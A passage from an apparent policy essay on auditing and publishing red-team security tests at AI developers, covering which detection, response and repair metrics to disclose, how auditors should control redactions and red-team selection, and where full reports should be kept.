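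| Outcome | A full record of the attack | Whether the team removed enough of the marker file, and what help it had |
| Detection | The time and cause of every alert | The time until a person recognised the attack |
| Response | Each action and who approved it | The time until the attackers had lost all access, and whether the test included a weekend |
| Hunts | The searches, the logs used and the results | The share of planted traces that the hunters found |
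| Repairs | Each weakness and its cause | How many serious findings remain unrepaired after 90 days |

Publishing these times could help attackers too. A thief who learns that a company took nine days to notice a red team will try to finish sooner. The company could publish ranges, such as "one to two weeks", and delay publication until it has fixed the worst problems. But it should not be able to delay indefinitely, because the companies with the slowest detection have the most reason to do so.

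Developers can publish the number of unrepaired security findings more safely than they can describe them. A report of "two serious findings, both more than 90 days old" gives a customer or regulator a reason to ask questions without telling an attacker where to look. The auditor should decide which findings are serious. Otherwise, a company could improve its figures by labelling a serious flaw in its backup service as minor.

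The company could ask the auditor to remove details that would help an attacker, but the auditor should decide what to cut and state whether the cuts change the conclusion. METR and Redwood made such a statement when OpenAI removed non-public information from their report on the Hugging Face attack. The auditor should also choose or approve the red team, since a company could publish excellent results by picking weak attackers.

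An auditor who worked for several developers would hold a list of each one's weaknesses, and a syndicate might find the auditor easier to break into than any of the developers. The full reports should therefore stay on the developers' own systems, where the auditor can read them but not take copies away.
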